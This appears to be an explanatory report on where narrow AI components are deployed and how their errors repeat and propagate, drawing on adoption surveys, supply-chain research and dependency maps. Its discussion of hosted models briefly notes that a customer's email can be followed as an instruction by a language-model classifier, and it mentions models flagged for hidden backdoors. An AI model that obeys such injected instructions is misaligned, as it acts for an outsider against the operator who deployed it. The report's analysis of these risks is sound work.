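# How widely narrow AI systems are deployed, and how their failures spread through the products that contain them

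## What narrow AI components are and how products come to contain them

A narrow AI component is a model that does one fixed task inside a larger product. Spam filters, the speech recognition in a dictation app, the number-plate readers at a car park and the fraud scores that banks attach to card payments all depend on such components. People seldom buy one by itself. It usually comes as part of a phone, a payroll package or a hospital records system. People tend to stop calling a component "AI" once it works reliably. Optical character recognition, which turns a picture of text into text, was once a central research problem and is now an ordinary feature of scanners.

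Every component makes errors at some rate. How far those errors reach depends on the component's deployment breadth, meaning the number of products, organisations, sites and people it serves. The same text-recognition model might be used in one archive's catalogue or in thousands of office products.

### A model with one job

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines narrow AI as a model or system for "only one specific task or a few very similar tasks", such as ranking search results or playing chess. General-purpose AI can perform a variety of tasks. The glossary also distinguishes a model, which turns inputs into predictions, classifications or new content, from a system, which combines one or more models with other parts such as a chat interface.

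The boundary between a model and a system is not clearly defined. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and found the definitions ambiguous and inconsistent. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds everything else, including the interface that handles inputs and outputs. The distinction matters when assigning responsibility for a failure. In one Chinese case they discuss, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the application rather than the underlying model because the parts the developers had added elicited the output.

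A general-purpose model can do a narrow component's job. Suppose an online shop uses a large language model to sort customer emails. The developer writes one fixed instruction, permits four answers (refund, delivery, complaint, other) and discards anything else, so the product doesn't use the model's other abilities. The system labels emails as a purpose-built classifier would, and the shop can measure its error rate by comparing the labels with those its staff would choose. EU law makes a similar distinction. Under *Recital 100* of the AI Act, on the European Commission's website, a system that contains a general-purpose model counts as general-purpose when the integration makes it capable of serving a variety of purposes, so the email sorter, which serves only one, does not count.

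*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) defines narrowness more broadly, by who does the adapting. Under this definition, even a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many uses, is narrow if people must re-prompt or retrain it whenever the context changes in a way that matters. This would make most current models narrow wherever they run, so whether a system has a fixed task is a more useful test for tracing failures through products.

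A general-purpose model confined to sorting email still differs from a classifier built for the task. A provider may update the model to make it better at programming, and the update can change how it labels the shop's email, even though nobody intended that. A customer can also write an email that the language model follows as an instruction, and classifiers that only sort have no closely comparable weakness.

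### Routes into a product

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls an organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work; the receiver is downstream. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* lists software libraries, application programming interfaces (APIs, through which one program calls another), direct download and physical copy as ways to bring a general-purpose model to market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds cloud services and integration into applications. These routes differ in who can see the component, who can change it and how soon a change reaches the downstream organisation.

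The shop's email sorter is a typical hosted service. The shop sends each message over the network to the model provider's computers, which return a label. Only the provider can see the model. The shop sees what it sends and receives, and its customers usually see neither. The provider can also change the model, and the change takes effect from the next request. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that developers test a new version of an ordinary software library before choosing to adopt it, whereas a hosted model's behaviour can change without a new version number.

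Developers can partly protect their products from model changes by calling a dated snapshot, which stays fixed, instead of an alias, which the provider may point at newer versions, as *LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat", which has stayed available since May 2024 while the company moved the model behind it through several versions. All nine providers in the paper's sample offered dated or versioned names, but only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias stood for. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering requests was the one in the provider's published safety evaluations. A provider can also change the filters, hidden instructions and routing around a model without changing the model's name.

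Model snapshots also expire. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) collected code changes in which open-source projects moved away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Notice periods ran from two weeks to a year, and Kim estimates that 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date. In a hand-checked sample, only 40% of the genuine late moves were repairs to products in use, so the 82% figure overstates how often products broke. Some failures were hard to notice. After the model behind one app for identifying animal breeds was retired, the app's error handling returned "Golden Retriever" every time.

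A review site that wants to separate positive comments from negative ones can instead download a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run the model on its own machines. Anyone with the file can inspect the weights, but they need to test the model to learn much about how it behaves. The site decides whether and when to replace the model, so any change arrives with one of the site's own releases. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, followed 323 open-source projects and found model changes in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, about a third of the frequency for software libraries. The publisher loses control of the copies because nobody can recall open weights after release, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

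Downloaded models are also hard to trace, because they have no widely adopted equivalent of the package managers that handle a program's libraries, according to *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025). *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced one sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads to 449 code repositories and to 82 applications on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Other developers had trained 24 further models from it.

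An employer that buys recruitment software may acquire several models without choosing any of them. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example: a character-recognition tool feeds a text extractor, which feeds a model that predicts candidate quality, which feeds the hiring tool. The employer sees the final ranking, while the recruitment vendor sees the suppliers it deals with and perhaps theirs, but generally not the whole chain. The vendor and its suppliers can change the models, but the employer can at most adjust settings. A change may arrive overnight if the software runs in the vendor's data centre, but it can take months if someone has to install the new version on the employer's own computers.

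A video doorbell that distinguishes people from cats carries its model in firmware, the software on the device itself. The householder sees only the alerts. The manufacturer can change the model by sending out an update, but sometimes needs help from the chip or camera supplier that built it. The update may reach connected doorbells over days or weeks. A doorbell that has lost its connection, or whose manufacturer has ended support, keeps its existing model and any faults in it.

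A model can stay the same for months while the data file it reads is updated often. For example, a ticket-selling website that screens out automated visitors may rely on a scoring model that reads a new file of traffic characteristics every few minutes, as Cloudflare's bot-scoring system does. The website's owner sees a score or a blocked visitor, but not the file. An automated job at the security supplier writes each version of the file, usually without a person reading it, and copies it to servers around the world within minutes. Engineers commonly release new program code in stages, starting with a small share of users and widening the release only if checks pass. There is little time for a staged release when a data file has to keep up with attackers.

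Products often combine these routes. The character-recognition tool inside the recruitment software may itself be a hosted service. If it is, the vendor's careful release schedule does not protect the employer from changes that the tool's provider makes between releases.

### Error rates and thresholds

Many components that sort or screen produce a score, and the product turns the score into an action by comparing it with a decision threshold. For example, a hypothetical mail filter scores each message from 0 to 100 and blocks everything at 50 or above. It receives 1,000 messages, of which 100 are spam. It blocks 90 of the spam messages and lets through the other 10, which are false negatives. It also blocks 18 of the 900 genuine messages, which are false positives. The filter therefore makes 28 errors in 1,000 messages, an error rate of 2.8%.

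| Threshold and mail | False positives | False negatives | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, with 100 spam messages in 1,000 | 18 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 2.8% |
| 80, with the same messages | 3 of 900 | 25 of 100 | 2.8% |
| 50, with 500 spam messages in 1,000 | 10 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 6.0% |

Raising the threshold to 80 leaves the error rate unchanged, but the filter blocks fewer genuine messages and lets more spam into the inbox. The last row shows the original filter in a product that attracts more spam. It catches the same proportion of spam and blocks the same proportion of genuine mail as before, but its error rate more than doubles. A supplier's published error rate therefore may not hold in a customer's product. Customers also often set the threshold themselves, so two products with the same component can treat the same message differently.

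Exposure is the number of uses, people or decisions that a component's errors can affect in a given period. A filter that handles ten million messages a day with a 2.8% error rate makes 280,000 errors a day.

### Repetition, propagation and common cause

Those 280,000 errors can occur without any breakdown. If the filter tends to block small charities that ask for bank transfers, it will do so in every inbox it serves while working as built. Engineers who watch only for outages will miss this repetition of a common error. The remedies are retraining the filter, changing its threshold or giving senders a way to appeal.

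Propagation is the spread of a fault from one component or organisation to others that depend on it. In the recruitment chain, suppose the character-recognition tool misreads "2019–2024" on a scanned CV as "2019–2021". The extractor records a three-year gap in employment, the quality model lowers the score and the hiring tool drops the applicant. The later tools all worked correctly, but on a wrong input. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes similar "flow-on effects" in a customer-service chatbot whose model, hosting and safety filters come from different parties, none of whom may be able to see the whole system. A check between components can stop propagation. For example, the recruitment software could ask applicants to confirm their dates.

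In a common-cause failure, one shared fault or event produces several failures. Two shops that have never exchanged data can lose their email sorters in the same minute because both relied on a model that the provider has just switched off. Checks between the shops would not prevent this, but having a second supplier might. Kim's data include evidence of such events. In the week after Anthropic shut down its Claude 3.5 Haiku model, open-source developers made fixes at 25 times the weekly rate of the preceding eight weeks.

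One incident can involve both propagation and common cause, depending on which systems one compares. When a provider sends a bad update to fifty shops, the fault propagates from the provider to each shop, and the shops' failures have a common cause.

Correlated failure is the broader term for failures that occur together more often than independent failures would. If two independent filters each miss 10% of spam, both will miss the same message about 1% of the time. If both contain the same model with the same threshold, both will miss the same 10%. Correlation does not prove that a shared component is to blame, because two separately built text-recognition tools may both misread the same coffee-stained page.

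### Why firms share components

The most obvious reason firms buy AI components from outside suppliers is cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Firms can still build small, specialised models themselves, and *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) lists this option alongside adapting foundation models. But a doorbell maker that built its own model would have to collect and label pictures of people and cats, then employ staff to maintain the model. Hopkins and colleagues regard the move to outside suppliers as a sign of the industry's healthy growth, because it lowers costs and lets each organisation specialise.

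Specialisation can also improve accuracy. A supplier that only reads scanned documents sees more kinds of document than any one employer does. If a firm's home-made filter would get 6% of messages wrong and a shared one gets 2.8% wrong, switching more than halves the errors. This is still an improvement in overall accuracy even if the remaining errors now fall on the same people in product after product. Such repeated errors are the central worry in research on algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms.

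Firms that share a component also pool their testing of it. A firm that uses the component 1,000 times a month would take ten months, on average, to encounter a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses. Across a thousand such firms, the fault would appear about a hundred times a month, and one repair could serve them all. This works only if users report the fault, the maker fixes it and the repair reaches the products. A hosted provider can deliver a repair to every customer at once, but downloaded weights are harder to fix. Of 16,977 models that a security database had publicly flagged as unsafe, Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 still named in the code of at least one open-source project. None of the recurring usage patterns they extracted included a check of where a model came from. The flags mainly concern files that can run hostile code or hide a backdoor, not ordinary wrong answers, and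 a mention in code does not prove that anyone ran the model.

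## Surveys and official lists of where AI is deployed

Statistics agencies count the firms that use AI, financial regulators count the AI systems inside firms, and the US medical regulator lists the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. These official sources are a starting point for estimating exposure, but they do not track which products contain a given AI component or how often people use it.

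### Firms that use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share that had at 19.8% as of 3 May 2026. TechInformed reported a slightly newer figure from a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026.

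These percentages give a two-person café and a national bank the same weight. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% used AI, compared with less than 20% of firms with four or fewer. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, reports that 18% of firms used AI and that those firms employed 32% of workers. The second figure is probably closer to exposure, because large firms tend to handle more transactions. It can still mislead, because an airline with one AI rostering tool adds its whole workforce to the figure, while a ten-person company that scores payments for thousands of shops adds only ten workers.

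The wording of the question also matters. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about use "in any business function". The Federal Reserve (2026) found that around 9% of firms were using AI at the end of June 2025, matching the share that had expected at the start of the year to be using it by then. By the end of the year the figure was about 18%. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculated that adoption grew by 68% in the year to September, before the wording changed. At that pace, 9% in June would have become roughly 12% by December. The other six points probably came from the new wording, faster adoption, or both, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

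The new question captures more businesses that use narrow components, which is useful for studying them, but it also captures more businesses that use only other kinds of AI. A builder who uses AI to screen job applicants can now answer yes, even though screening isn't part of constructing a building. So can a builder whose only AI is a chatbot for drafting emails.

Surveys of individuals give even higher figures. About 41% of respondents to the Real-Time Population Survey reported using generative AI for work in November 2025, according to Allen. That is more than twice the share of firms that report using AI, even though generative AI is only one kind of AI. Large employers account for some of the gap. Some staff may also use tools that the person answering for their company doesn't know about.

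The European Union's headline figure looks almost the same as the American one. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, counts enterprises with ten or more employees that use AI "to conduct their business". BTA's *8.55% of Bulgarian Enterprises with 10 or More Employees Use AI*, a news agency report on the 2025 results, put the share at one in five, up from 13.5% in 2024, with a range from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. The EU and US figures are similar partly because Eurostat leaves out the smallest firms and the Census Bureau includes them. A US survey limited to firms with ten or more employees would probably give a higher number.

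Eurostat also breaks its figure down by type of use. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reported that analysing written language was the most common, at 11.8% of enterprises. This breakdown is more useful for tracing faults than knowing only whether a firm uses AI, but the category still groups a firm that sorts its own post with one that reads contracts for other companies.

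### Four answers for one sector

Estimates of the share of UK financial firms that use AI range from 21% to 99%. The lowest figure comes from a government survey cited in the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector’s ‘connective tissue’* reports the highest, which comes from Finastra, a company that sells software to financial institutions. Two editions of a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gave figures in between. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports the earlier edition, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) summarises the results of the October 2026 edition.

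| Survey | Who answered | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Financial and real estate firms | Early 2025 | 21% |
| Bank of England and FCA | 118 financial firms | Published November 2024 | 75% |
| Bank of England and FCA | 196 financial firms | Published October 2026 | 86% |
| Finastra | UK financial services firms | 2026 | 99% |

The 54-point difference between the first two rows is due much more to the samples than to growth in AI use, because the figures are only months apart. Of the 118 firms in the 2024 survey, 50 were UK banks and 18 were international banks, whereas the government's category included estate agents and other property businesses. The Bank and the FCA also used a broad definition of AI, covering computer systems that do tasks "which previously required human intelligence", which includes statistical scoring models that a small firm might call software.

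The government's figure is the better guide to how common AI is among all financial businesses, while the regulators' figure better reflects its use at the banks and insurers that hold most customers' accounts and policies. Finastra's 99% deserves less weight than either, because the company sells technology to the firms it surveyed.

### Systems and suppliers inside financial firms

The Bank of England and the FCA also ask firms how many AI systems they have. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reported that almost half of firms in the latest edition of the survey had ten or fewer, while the ten firms with the most held 43% of all the systems reported. In 2024 the median firm had nine uses of AI, but the median was 39 among large UK banks and 49 among large international ones. The 86% of firms that "use AI" therefore include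 some with a single tool and others with dozens.

Firms also rate each system's materiality, based on factors such as how many customers it affects and how important it is to business decisions. The share of systems rated high fell from 16% in 2024 to about 7% in 2026, but their number rose, so the total number of reported systems must have more than doubled. Part of that increase comes from the larger sample, and the regulators cautioned against comparing editions directly.

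Outside suppliers provided 39% of all systems in 2026, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. They provided 53% of high-materiality systems in 2026, up from 35% in 2024. Of every 1,000 systems that firms reported in 2026, about 70 were highly material, and about 37 of those came from outside. In the 2024 survey, third parties supplied 65% of AI uses in human resources and 64% in risk and compliance, compared with a third overall. Recruitment software that relies on a chain of unseen suppliers is therefore a fairly typical case.

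Most of these findings could hold even if every firm had a different supplier. To measure how far firms share suppliers, the 2024 survey had each respondent list its top three providers of cloud computing, models and data. The three most common names made up 73% of mentions for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data. The figure for models was only 18% in 2022. DIGIT noted that the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of reported relationships in 2026.

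Readers can easily mistake a supplier's share of relationships for the share of firms that use it, which can be much larger. If every bank names one cloud company that all the banks use and two that no other bank uses, the shared company has only a third of the relationships, but its failure would affect every bank.

The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) comes closer to counting firms. It draws on 628 institutions, vendors and regulators in 151 jurisdictions, according to *FinTech firms lead as AI becomes mainstream in finance* (Prabhudesai, 2026). Among the industry respondents, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. The three largest cloud providers served more than 80% of these respondents.

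Since 76% and 57% add up to 133%, at least 33% of those firms must use both OpenAI and Google. A second supplier might protect a firm when the first one fails, but only if the second can take over the same task. A bank that uses one company's model to read documents and another's to help programmers depends on both companies and has no backup for either task.

Neither survey records which model each product uses. Two banks may buy from the same company but run different models, or buy fraud tools from rival vendors that rely on the same model. Tracing those links requires dependency maps and component lists, which researchers build from other data.

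UK policy has so far concentrated on cloud providers. The Treasury has designated four suppliers, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, as critical third parties, which puts them under the direct oversight of the financial regulators. A specialist company whose fraud model ran in most of the country's banks would not come under that oversight unless the Treasury designated it too.

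### Authorised devices and government uses

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices that it has authorised for sale. The 4 September 2026 update had 1,614 entries, 76% of them in radiology, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) also puts the total at over 1,600. Most of these devices are strictly narrow components, such as software that only looks for bleeding on a brain scan.

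The list counts authorisations, so it doesn't show how many installations exist. The 1,614 devices would amount to 1,614 installations if each were used in one hospital, and 1.6 million if each were used in 1,000. An entry doesn't prove that any hospital bought the device. The list also doesn't show use abroad, although *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) observes that FDA clearance often serves as a gateway to sale in other countries.

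The FDA also warns that the list is not comprehensive. Its staff find devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the summaries of marketing authorisations and in device classifications. The list could therefore omit a device whose manufacturer describes its software as "automated image analysis", even if it works like devices that are listed.

The list is long, but evidence about how the devices perform in ordinary care is limited. Lunde searched trial registries and medical literature for the 1,357 devices cleared up to 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. Manufacturers may well have measured accuracy before authorisation, but a device's error rate can change with a hospital's mix of patients, as the spam filter's did with its mix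 of mail.

US federal agencies publish inventories of their own AI uses, listed by use case. A chatbot for one office and a system that checks benefit claims nationwide can each count as one entry. The inventories also leave out national security uses, so they are not a complete count of AI in government. Unlike business surveys, they name the agency and describe the purpose, which gives investigators a starting point.

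### Components that nobody reports

About 14% of US retail businesses told the Census Bureau in spring 2026 that they used AI. But most shops take card payments, which banks commonly run through fraud-scoring models. A shopkeeper can truthfully answer that the shop doesn't use AI, even though it loses sales if one of these models fails. Surveys of AI use therefore miss many of the businesses that a model's errors can affect.

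Other respondents don't recognise the AI in software they bought. Among financial firms using or planning to use AI in 2024, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used and 34% a complete one. Third-party models were the main reason for the partial understanding. Respondents also put embedded or "hidden" models among the risks they expected to grow most over the next three years. According to Wraight, 24% in the 2026 survey reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems built in-house, and 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts.

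The firms in the financial survey are regulated, and many have specialist staff whose work includes tracking models. A small employer that rents recruitment software has less reason to ask what AI it contains and less power to get an answer. Undercounting of embedded AI is therefore probably worse in the general business surveys than in the financial one, although neither kind of survey measures it directly.

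Surveys can also overstate the share of firms that use AI, because vendors have a commercial reason to label ordinary software as AI and respondents may repeat the label. This would do little to correct the omission of older components such as character recognition. An audit that compared a sample of survey answers with the software those firms run would show which error is larger.

### From a count to exposure

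Take an invented component that is wrong on 1% of uses and handles 10 million uses a day. It makes 100,000 errors a day. If people catch some of the errors before they do harm, the number that gets through is:

uses × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

The table below applies this to the same component at two levels of use.

| Share of errors caught | Errors getting through at 10,000 uses a day | Errors getting through at 10 million uses a day |
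|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100,000 |
| 50% | 50 | 50,000 |
| 90% | 10 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 1,000 |

Better checking reduces harm by the largest factor when checks already catch most errors. Going from no checks to catching half the errors halves the harm, but going from 90% to 99% cuts it by a factor of ten. The number falls a hundredfold from the first row to the last.

The number of uses is the most important figure missing from public counts. It accounts for a thousandfold difference between the two columns, and none of the surveys or lists above includes it. An entry on the FDA's list could fit either column. The error rate is usually less uncertain because suppliers often publish one, and even if it doubles in a customer's product, the result only doubles.

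A company that runs the component can count its uses from logs, so its largest unknown is the share of errors caught. The logs record what the component decided, and an error that nobody noticed looks the same as a correct answer. In the 2024 financial survey, only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions, which suggests that people had some part in nearly all the others, but this figure doesn't measure how many mistakes they found. According to DIGIT, in 2026 only around half of the firms that completed the full questionnaire reported ongoing monitoring of their systems.

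Catching a high share of errors is also expensive at large volumes. If one reviewer can check 500 cases a day, checking all 10 million would take 20,000 reviewers. With 1,000 reviewers, the company could check 5% of cases. If it picked those cases at random and the reviewers spotted 80% of the errors they saw, they would catch 4% of all errors, and 96,000 a day would still get through. The company would do better to send reviewers the 5% of cases where the component's confidence was lowest. If those cases contained half of all errors, the same staff would catch 40% and let 60,000 through. This works less well for mistakes the component makes with high confidence, because those cases are not sent to reviewers.

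The calculation so far assumes a steady error rate. If uses were spread evenly over the day and a faulty update made the component wrong on every use for one hour, the component would make about 417,000 errors in that hour, more than it normally makes in four days.

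## Dependency maps and component lists

Dependency maps record what relies on what, so they can reveal shared components that surveys miss. A product's maker can also publish a component list, an inventory of the software and models inside the product. If enough makers did so, investigators could combine their lists into a map.

### How to read a dependency map

A dependency map is a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows. A node can be an organisation, a model, a dataset or a piece of software. Cen et al. and Hopkins et al. both draw each arrow from the supplier to the recipient. In the recruitment chain described earlier, the arrows lead from the character-recognition tool towards the hiring tool.

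A node's descendants are all the nodes reachable from it by following the arrows forwards, and its ancestors are all those reachable by following them backwards. A fault that spreads only through recorded links can reach only the faulty component's descendants, so if the map is complete, the number of descendants is an upper limit on how many other components the fault can affect.

A chokepoint is a node that many routes pass through and that has no ready substitute. Every tool in the recruitment chain is a chokepoint for the employer, because the chain has only one route. If the vendor added a second character-recognition tool that could take over when the first failed, neither would be a chokepoint.

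A cycle is a route that leads back to its starting point. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a language model that writes articles, which its developer then collects from the web to train the next version. Each component in a cycle is both upstream and downstream of the others, and a model's errors can come back to it as training data.

Hopkins and colleagues use the term "hidden interactions" for links between ancestors that an organisation cannot see. For example, an employer might buy screening tools from two rival vendors to check one against the other, without knowing that both tools rely on the same text extractor.

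### A map of six products

The invented map below has six products and three components. "Essential" means the product stops working without the component. "Optional" means people can do the component's job by hand while it is down, for instance by typing in details from a document.

| Product | Text reader | Identity checker | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expense app | Optional | – | – |
| Archive search | Essential | – | – |
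| Bank account opening | Optional | Essential | – |
| Car rental | Optional | Essential | – |
| Flat letting | Optional | Essential | – |
| Insurance claims | Optional | – | Optional |

The map has ten links. The text reader has six of them, the identity checker three and the translator one, so their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared shares:

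0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46

The HHI is 1 when one supplier has everything. With three suppliers, its minimum is one third, when their shares are equal. Its reciprocal is easier to interpret. Here it is 1 ÷ 0.46, or about 2.2, so these three components are as concentrated as 2.2 components of equal size.

The text reader accounts for 0.36 of the 0.46, so anyone relying on the index would worry about it first, even though losing it would stop only the archive search and slow the other five products. Losing the identity checker would stop three products, and losing the translator would stop none.

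The text reader is still a serious concern because its mistakes can go unnoticed. If it misreads certain handwritten sevens as ones, the wrong numbers can enter all six products, and nobody switches to typing by hand because nothing appears to be broken. In this map, the HHI identifies the component that can repeat the same mistake most widely, and the loss test identifies the component that can cause the largest outage.

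Reducing concentration among text readers can leave products just as dependent on the identity checker. Suppose the three products that check identities switch to a rival text reader. The shares become 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and the HHI falls to 0.28. A mistake peculiar to one text reader now reaches at most three products, but a failure of the identity checker can still stop the same three.

Both tests also depend on how far back the map traces dependencies. Suppose the identity checker in the original arrangement uses the text reader to read passports. The table has no row for that link because it joins two components. Losing the text reader would then stop the identity checker and its three products as well as the archive search, for a total of four products. The HHI would still be 0.46 because it counts only direct links to products.

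### Mapping companies from public documents

The map that Cen and colleagues published in November 2026 covers organisations. It starts from 36 "seed" companies and research groups that provide large models, including OpenAI, Google and Mistral. For each month since November 2022, a program searched Google for each seed's name with words such as "partnership", "licensing" or "acquisition". It also ran the searches on TechCrunch, VentureBeat and Yahoo Finance. A language model then read each page twice and extracted pairs of related organisations, with the type, direction and status of each relationship and the evidence for it.

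This produced 100,079 relationships among 15,406 distinct names. The researchers merged names that belonged to one company, such as DeepMind and Google. They removed individual people, relationships that had ended and rivalries, then dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times. The filtered map has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

To test the extraction, the researchers compared 50 randomly chosen relationships with their sources on five fields: the article's title, the two names, the type and the status. Forty-five were right on all five. One had the wrong status, "proposed" instead of "established", and the researchers could not check the other four, in some cases because the page no longer existed. This suggests a low error rate for these fields, at one in 46 checkable relationships. The researchers did not check the direction of the link, which determines whom a fault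 would reach, and a check of this kind cannot find relationships that the searches missed.

The map can show a supplier's indirect customers as well as its direct ones. For example, OpenAI supplies models to Microsoft, and ByteDance has access to those models through a licence for Microsoft's Azure cloud. A list of ByteDance's direct suppliers might omit OpenAI.

Cen and colleagues rank organisations by several measures of centrality, or importance to a network. The simplest is degree, the number of links. Google has the most with 1,345, followed by NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. These totals include investments and partnerships, which need not carry technical faults. Links in which one organisation supplies goods or services to another are a better guide. Google has 426 of these and Amazon has 198, but they have almost the same number of descendants within two steps, 1,019 and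 1,018. A supplier can reach much of the network through a few well-connected customers, so its number of direct links is a poor measure of how far its faults could spread.

Other measures give different orders, though Google also comes first on betweenness centrality, which measures how often an organisation lies on the shortest route between two others. OpenAI leads on PageRank, which gives extra weight to links with other important organisations. SpringRank estimates how far upstream an organisation sits. Applied to supply links, it puts the chipmaker TSMC at the top and US government bodies near the bottom.

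To look for chokepoints, the researchers grouped organisations that deal mainly with one another and counted each organisation's neighbours in other groups. Among relationships involving models, OpenAI has 213 such neighbours, Google 177 and Anthropic 168. The gap is wider in computing hardware, where NVIDIA has 165 and second-placed AMD has 48. These companies connect parts of the industry that otherwise have less to do with each other, but that alone doesn't make them chokepoints. In the six-product example, the text reader had the most links, yet most of its customers could manage without it. The company map doesn't record whether customers have a substitute ready.

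The map also contains cycles, and some of the clearest are financial. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi company. G42 was a founding partner of the investment firm MGX, MGX invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Financial trouble could spread around this loop, but a model's misreading of a scanned form could not, because most of the links do not carry a model's output.

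### Concentration in the company map

Cen and colleagues calculated the HHI for several parts of the map, using only established relationships between companies.

| Part of the map | Companies | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies | Share held by the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All relationships | 3,677 | 0.020 | 51 | 80% |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 28 | 85% |
| Computing hardware | 740 | 0.054 | 18 | 86% |
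| Data | 559 | 0.026 | 38 | 71% |

The links involving models are therefore as concentrated as if about 28 companies shared them equally, although 1,204 companies take part. Hardware is even more concentrated.

The map counts reported relationships, whereas economists usually calculate the HHI from sales, so these figures do not measure market share. The map also counts a relationship again in each month that documents mention it. Microsoft and OpenAI have investment links in 48 months, partnership links in 47 and supply links in 39, which makes at least 134 of the 37,472 links. A specialist that supplied fraud models to forty banks but never announced the contracts would add no links. The researchers expect that weighting companies by revenue would probably show higher concentration.

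The search method also affects the result. Every search named one of the 36 seeds, so the seeds were bound to collect many links. If every link on the full map joined a seed to a non-seed company, and links were spread evenly among the seeds and evenly among the other companies, the HHI would be equivalent to about 140 equal companies, even though the map contained 3,677. The measured figure is 51, so the choice of seeds cannot explain all the concentration, but it could explain much of it. Heavier press coverage of famous companies could explain more.

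The researchers also conclude that concentration has risen over time, but their evidence is mixed. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when all companies have equally many links to 1 when one company has them all, fell in 2023 and then rose, as did the share held by the top 10%. But the reciprocal of the HHI also rose, which alone would indicate less concentration. The measures can diverge when many small companies enter the network, because they widen the gap between typical and large companies while reducing the largest companies' shares of the total. The risk that one supplier's failure affects everyone depends more on those largest shares than on the number of small companies, so the trend is less worrying than the Gini coefficient suggests.

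The larger obstacle to tracing faults is that the map's nodes are organisations, so it doesn't systematically show which products contain which models. Some of the one-sentence descriptions attached to links name a product, such as the description of xAI's Grok model powering features on the social network X. Searches that begin with the providers of large general models are also likely to miss the makers of number-plate readers and other specialised components.

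### Maps of models and software

The earlier *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) mapped the components themselves, documenting 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications from 63 organisations, joined by 356 dependencies. It recorded, for example, that Microsoft's Bing search engine relied on OpenAI's GPT-4. An investigator who heard of a fault in GPT-4 could follow that link to Bing, which is harder to do on a map of companies.

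Such a map is hard to keep complete. The project's creators hoped volunteers would maintain it, but its 70 applications were a small number even then, and fewer than Nguyen and colleagues later found for a single sentiment classifier.

Model-sharing sites make it easier to map how models descend from one another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed connections among two million models on Hugging Face. A typical family starts with a base model. Other developers train copies of it for particular tasks, and still others adapt those copies. A model may have more than one parent, because developers can merge several models into one or train a small model to imitate a large one. A family map helps investigators decide which models to test for an inherited fault, but they also need to know where each model is in use to learn which products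 are at risk.

A model also needs ordinary software to prepare its data, run it and connect it to a product. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) mapped this software in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*. The arrows in their map run the other way, from the user of a component to the component. They listed the tasks needed to build and run an AI system, from collecting data to serving answers, and chose open-source projects that perform them. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an engineering blog, documented its use in production.

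The resulting collection contained 48 projects, which declared 4,664 direct dependencies. Including indirect dependencies brought the total to 11,508 packages. The projects had 82.6 million lines of code and the packages added another 309 million, so an engineer who picks the 48 projects also brings in nearly four times as much code that other people selected.

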